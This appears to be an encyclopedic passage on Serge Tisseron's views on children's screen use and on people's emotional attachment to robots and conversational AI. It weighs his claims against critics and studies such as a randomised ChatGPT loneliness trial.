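Some critics wanted much stricter limits. The neuroscientist Michel Desmurget argued in 2019 for no screens before age six and less than an hour a day after that. Anne-Lise Ducanda, a doctor in the public child health service, claimed in a widely watched 2017 video that excessive exposure to screens causes symptoms like those of autism. Missonnier considers Desmurget's book alarmist, but he also criticizes 3-6-9-12 as the prime example of experts handing out orders to parents.

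A rule about hours can miss a family difficulty behind a child's screen use, as it would have in Missonnier's own case. Victor, aged three and a half, ate only in front of cartoons on a tablet. In the consultations, his mother talked about her guilt at not having breastfed him and her fear that formula milk had poisoned him. Victor gave up the tablet at meals after his father started telling him stories. Simply removing it might have left the parents with a child who would not eat.

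Tisseron shares this distrust of counting hours, and the 2013 opinion criticises studies that measure only screen time. The Haut Conseil de la santé publique, which advises the government on public health, reached a similar view in 2020. It blamed the habits and surroundings that go with screens, such as poor sleep and inactivity, more than exposure itself. It saw no case for a total ban after the age of three unless parents and children interact badly or too little.

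The evidence on younger children is less settled. In 2019 the child psychiatrist Bruno Falissard called the data behind fears for their development very thin, but asked whether parents should wait for actual disorders before worrying. His question is a reasonable argument for caution and counts against the opinion's support for tablets. The association's 2025 advice to "stop the screens" before age three is stricter than both the opinion and the original rule, which covered only television, so on babies, at least, Tisseron's side has moved towards its critics.

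### Hearings and recent policy

Tisseron gave evidence to President Macron's commission on children and screens and to an inquiry into TikTok and social networks. In a declaration of interests, he lists both hearings and his earnings from books and talks, and states that he receives nothing as president of the 3-6-9-12 association. However, the association's free flyer recommends his book of the same name, which he revised in 2024.

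In its April 2024 report, the presidential commission concluded that uncontrolled access and weak regulation were exposing children to pornography and extreme violence, and that the danger was greater where adults and children talked little. It recommended keeping children off social networks until 15, three years later than Tisseron's original rule. His guidelines are mainly for parents, but by 2019 he was also asking schools and public authorities to act against the collection of personal data, the competition for users' attention and online pornography.

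In a 2003 text, Tisseron argues that education about images should prepare children to live with every image they may come across, by helping them find meaning, recognise their emotions and tell pictures on a screen from pictures in their heads. The Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Psychologue de l'Éducation nationale* (2026), an examination paper for future school psychologists, pairs this text with extracts from the commission's report. It also mentions a trial in 2024–2025, for which about 200 *collèges* volunteered, in which pupils put away their phones at school.

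One of the paper's case studies describes Daniel, a primary school pupil who has nightmares about a monster in an online game but cannot stop playing. He has not told his parents, because he is afraid they will take away his phone. Tisseron had warned parents in 2005 that seeing a disturbing image is less terrible for a child than believing his parents would never forgive him for it.

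## From robots to conversational AI

Tisseron's work on robots grew out of three subjects he had already studied: images, objects and empathy between people. In an interview about his book *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* (2015), he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that people usually keep the three apart. They use objects and throw them away, treat images as pictures of something else, and keep facial expressions and tones of voice for communicating with each other. A humanoid robot combines the three. Its owner can do what he likes with it, give it the appearance of an imaginary creature or a dead relative, and talk to it as he would to a person. The conversation depends on artificial empathy, in which a machine detects a person's emotions and simulates an emotional response without feeling anything.

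### Empathy in the consulting room

His account of empathy comes largely from therapy. Tisseron (2014), in *Plaidoyer pour une psychanalyse empathique*, complained that many psychoanalysts had become distant or even cold with their patients. He thought this distance had suited the prosperous decades from 1960 to 1990, when many people went into analysis to have their certainties shaken. Patients now arrived with exhausting jobs, unstable relationships and little self-confidence, and they needed a therapist who would help them regain it.

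Tisseron found a precursor in Sándor Ferenczi, a Hungarian analyst who recommended "tact" in the 1920s. Ferenczi's German word for it was *Einfühlung*, which translators now render as "empathy". Freud wrote to Ferenczi in 1928 that his own technical advice had mostly listed things to avoid, and that docile analysts had obeyed it as if it were taboo.

Tisseron distinguishes three levels of empathy. In direct empathy, I put myself in another person's place, emotionally and intellectually, without forgetting that we are different people. In reciprocal empathy, I also let them put themselves in my place. In mutual empathy, I accept that they can show me things about myself that I did not know. Tisseron wants analysts to develop mutual empathy, partly by showing their own emotions. He offers no figures on how patients fare with such therapists, and he admits that an empathic therapist is not necessarily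 a good one.

The essay already contains much of his later worry about machines. He writes that direct empathy can serve control as easily as mutual help, because understanding someone makes it easier to manipulate them. He also observes that people feel most sure that someone is a good listener when they see their own emotions on the listener's face, which is why they care so much about nods. A machine with a moving face could nod without doing anything else a good listener does.

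### The institute, the questionnaire and Nao

According to the directory Kananas, the stated purpose of Tisseron's institute, the IERHR, covers software bots as well as physical robots, so chatbots already fell within its field. Tisseron has said that the institute's main question is how machines not designed to replace people may still do so in some users' imagination.

To study this, he and two colleagues set out to measure empathy for robots. Tisseron, Tordo and Baddoura (2014), in *Testing Empathy with Robots*, split his scheme into four dimensions:

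| Dimension | What it means with a robot |
|---|---|
| Auto-empathy | Extending to the robot the empathy one has for oneself |
| Direct empathy | Attributing thoughts, emotions or intentions to the robot |
| Reciprocal empathy | Thinking that the robot can guess one's own emotions and thoughts |
| Intersubjective empathy | Thinking that the robot can reveal something about oneself |

Each dimension has four components (action, emotion, thought and assistance), which makes sixteen items. Reciprocal empathy for emotion, for example, concerns whether a person can accept that a robot feels what he feels. The three researchers expected auto-empathy to work less well with robots than with avatars, the figures that represent players in virtual worlds. A player who steers an avatar is watching his own actions. One user of the virtual world Second Life felt bubbles on her skin when her avatar got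 into a jacuzzi. A robot follows its own program, so its owner can more easily see it as someone else.

The sixteen items are theoretical categories, and the paper has no participants or results. The researchers planned to validate their questionnaire by July 2014, then use it with the general population and in a French and Japanese project on older people and a humanoid robot. They do not appear to have published a validation. They cited a brain-scanning study in which fourteen people watched a person or a dinosaur-shaped robot being petted or abused. The same emotional regions responded to both, though more strongly when the victim was human. This suggests that people feel something for robots, but it cannot show that their empathy divides into sixteen parts.

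The purpose of the measure also changed. In the paper, the researchers hoped to help disabled and older people accept assistance from robots. Tisseron later told Université Paris Cité that he wanted a test to identify the people best able to use robots, because someone with too much empathy for a machine struggles to give it orders or replace it. A high score could therefore count for or against giving someone a robot.

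Tisseron's former doctoral student Duris worked from 2016 to 2019 at a day hospital, where he ran workshops with robots and other digital media. He wrote his thesis on the small humanoid robot Nao as a support for relationships and group life among autistic young people. Tisseron and colleagues had suggested that autistic people may find a robot's gestures and expressions less worrying than a human being's because the robot's are predictable. Duris describes Nao as a partner for the therapist and a support for speech, a role that keeps other people at the centre of the treatment.

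### Simulated feeling, attachment and influence

In *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera*, Tisseron asks why people are so ready to believe that robots have real emotions, according to Papadoudi-Ros (2018) in *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m’aimera. Vers l’empathie artificielle*. Tisseron leaves aside the question of whether robots ever will have them. Part of his answer is that people already treat ordinary objects as slaves, witnesses to their past, accomplices and emotional partners. They have been just as ambivalent about images. In 787 the Church ruled that images were only signs, but many people went on believing that spirits inhabited them.

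Because of this habit, owners become attached to a machine that simulates affection. The head of the Japanese company SoftBank promoted its robot Pepper as having a heart. Tisseron replied that Pepper had no more heart than a washing machine, and that its simulated affection was meant to reassure people and get them to buy it.

Tisseron's most striking evidence of attachment comes from American soldiers who operated bomb-disposal robots, which were little more than boxes on tracks with an arm and a camera. Some soldiers became depressed when their robot was damaged. Some asked for military honours for a destroyed robot, or insisted that the same one be repaired and keep its serial number. War may be a special case, because a soldier who thinks a robot has saved his life may feel obliged to save it in return, as Tisseron and his two colleagues had pointed out in 2014.

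Attachment then lowers people's guard. Owners who trust a robot tell it more and forget the company behind it, which receives the data and can use them to influence its customers. Tisseron calls such robots super-servants and "super-informers". He told Université Paris Cité that robots of the same model would also use remote servers to share what they learned, so nobody would ever deal with just one robot. Owners would forget this even more easily if manufacturers gave each robot a slightly different personality.

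This last step has the least support. A company can collect data through a smart speaker whether or not users are attached to it, so attachment adds to the danger only if it makes people reveal more or resist less. In *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre*, Tisseron (2018) cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to target political advertising. The scandal is a good example of the misuse of personal data, but it did not involve affection for a machine.

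### "Humanising" robots and safeguards

Tisseron contrasts two ways of programming a robot. A humanoid robot, in his sense, is its owner's favourite companion. It is always attentive, never talks about itself, and is well placed to sell him things. A "humanising" robot brings people together. It might find neighbours who share its owner's interests, remind him of his relatives' birthdays and help him choose presents. The same machine could do both, but Tisseron expected manufacturers to prefer the first kind because it would be more profitable, unless customers refused to buy it. The humanising robot would help with loneliness, but the problem of surveillance would remain because the robot would need to know a great deal about its owner's friends, family and tastes.

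Tisseron accepts many uses of robots in care, including surgical robots, automated hospital trolleys, and robots that keep care-home residents mentally active. He also approves of humanoid robots that greet patients in hospital corridors and ask how they are. This seems to conflict with the 2015 book, in which he recommends that robots should not look like humans, children or animals. Nao also goes against that recommendation. In the 2018 article, he argues that robots should replace people only in tasks that involve no care or contact with others, such as dangerous or dirty work, and should otherwise help professionals do their jobs better. This could reconcile the two positions, since a humanlike robot is presumably less of a risk when a nurse or therapist is in charge.

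His safeguards fall under three headings:

- **Law:** protect privacy and free choice, ban advertisements that present robots as having emotions, and help workers to retrain.
- **Technology:** make robots easy to switch off, give them less personality, and remind users that they are machines, perhaps by making their casings transparent.
- **Education:** teach children to program robots, and to put them together and take them apart, from primary school.

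By Tisseron's own account, the reminders may not work very well, because knowing that a machine has no emotions does not stop people from treating it as if it did. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, his early conversation program. A transparent casing only reminds people of something they already know. Limits on data and advertising look more promising, because they would protect even people who remain under the illusion.

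### Talking machines

In *L'Emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* (2020), Tisseron extended the argument to machines with little or no body. By "talking machines" he means voice assistants, chatbots and robots that converse like people. He explained in Élucid's *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026) that a voice creates the illusion of a human presence, and that people might become as attached to these machines as to other people, or more so. He had already published this warning in the 2020 book, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people used smart speakers only to play music or hear the weather.

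He also applied his 3-6-9-12 guidelines to smart speakers and advised against them for children under six. He argued that children do not understand that others have thoughts of their own until they are about four and a half, and that they cannot know what the speaker does with their words. He was angry at an American campaign in which, he said, Amazon offered speakers to parents as a healthy alternative to screens.

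The computer scientist Laurence Devillers, who works on machines that detect emotions, challenged Tisseron in a 2020 podcast debate, which the association April transcribed as *Le robot, mon ami ?*. She thought frightening language made people forget how little the machines could do. She had watched many older, disabled and young people use them, and found that they rarely confused machines with human beings. In her view, people projected feelings onto a robot on purpose, as a child does with a teddy bear. She also thought people could learn to expose a machine by leading it into absurd answers.

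Tisseron replied that he was anticipating risks, not spreading fear. In a note he added to the transcript, he said the danger was that people would feel as familiar with machines as with their families, not that they would mistake machines for humans. Because of this familiarity, they would not be critical enough of attempts to manipulate them. He compared robots to cars in 1920, when governments left safety to the manufacturers.

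This is a good reply, because people can know they are talking to a machine and still confide in it. Devillers agreed that speech gives machines a power to manipulate, and her point about absurd answers is much weaker now that chatbots converse fluently. But her objection does count against some of Tisseron's earlier claims. In 2018 he warned that people might believe a robot could suffer and risk their lives to save it, which would require the confusion that she rarely saw.

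They agreed that robots should not become legal persons. The lawyer Alain Bensoussan disagrees. In Lexing (2019), he quotes Tisseron on robot empathy but argues for giving robots rights and duties. Tisseron has wanted the law to class people and animals together as sentient and to class robots separately, however lifelike they become. But in *Cinq concepts fondamentaux de la cyberpsychologie*, he predicted that people might start granting objects degrees of personhood.

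### Artificial memories and maternal machines

Tisseron's next book on AI was more personal. Proulx (2025), in *Serge Tisseron, Le jour où j’ai tué mon frère*, recounts how Tisseron was leafing through an album of his father's photographs when he noticed that a picture of himself with his brother was missing. He tried to recreate it, and his book examines how AI can produce photographs of things that people remember. By his theory of symbolisation, making such a picture could help someone come to terms with a memory. It could also replace the memory, because the software adds details that nobody saw.

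In *Machines maternelles* (2026), subtitled "when AI takes care of us", he turned to machines as carers. A few weeks before it appeared, he told teachers that many people look to AI for a kind of substitute mother (Fourcaud, 2026, *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns*). A chatbot that listens, comforts and never gets tired puts the user in the child's place. He had considered the opposite relationship in the 2014 paper on empathy, which discusses the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's idea that an older person would accept a robot more easily if she could treat it as her child and educate it with her smile.

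Tisseron told Élucid in September 2026 that social networks make money mainly from people's attention, while AI companies are building an economy of attachment by adapting their products to each person. He considers AI the most terrifying form of soft power ever invented, and wants society to treat it as a common good so that people keep their autonomy and critical judgement. A common good could mean public ownership, open access or strict regulation. These would have quite different effects, and a publicly owned chatbot could still be designed to make people fond of it.

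### Tool or colleague?

In 2018 Tisseron wrote that a robot must remain a tool like any other. In March 2026 he told the teachers to treat AI as a colleague rather than a tool, because it is full of errors and biases. The two pieces of advice are compatible because they answer different questions. The first concerns who should be in charge when a machine works with people, and nothing in the second suggests that a chatbot should replace a teacher or nurse. The second concerns how far to believe what a machine says, since people are more likely to question a colleague than to check a calculator.

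In 2018 Tisseron worried mainly that people would become too fond of machines and forget who programmed them. By 2026 he also worried that people would defer to machines. He said that AI often makes us feel like idiots and that some people in education treat it as an authority.

By his own theory, the new advice has a drawback. He blames designers for making AI seem human to keep people hooked, yet he himself recommends comparing it to a human. People also grow familiar with their colleagues, and familiarity was the danger he had described to Devillers. Advising people to check a chatbot's work as they would a colleague's would keep the useful part of the advice without encouraging them to think of the chatbot as a member of the team.

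### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

Tisseron's central prediction is that people will become attached to talking machines, and that this will make them dependent and easier to influence. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a randomised trial relevant to the first part of this prediction. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less.

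This apparent support for Tisseron is uncertain because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may simply have used it more. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, and the results of that comparison do not fit his emphasis on the voice very well. At first, those who used voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage shrank with heavy use.

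*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of twelve studies on robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement varied widely. Tisseron could answer that familiarity is enough for manipulation. He would then have to use the word "dependence" more carefully, as he has done with "addiction" in the case of video games.

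Neither the trial nor the review settles whether attachment makes people easier to influence. A better test would randomly assign people to a warm or neutral chatbot, then compare how much they reveal and how often they follow its recommendations, including bad ones.

In September 2024 the ethics committee of the CNRS (2024), the French national research organisation, called for large, long-term studies in realistic settings of the relationships people form with social robots, including their effects on attachment and autonomy. It also wanted researchers to ask whether robots should look human or simulate emotions at all. In November 2026 a French expert commission raised similar concerns about emotional dependence on AI.
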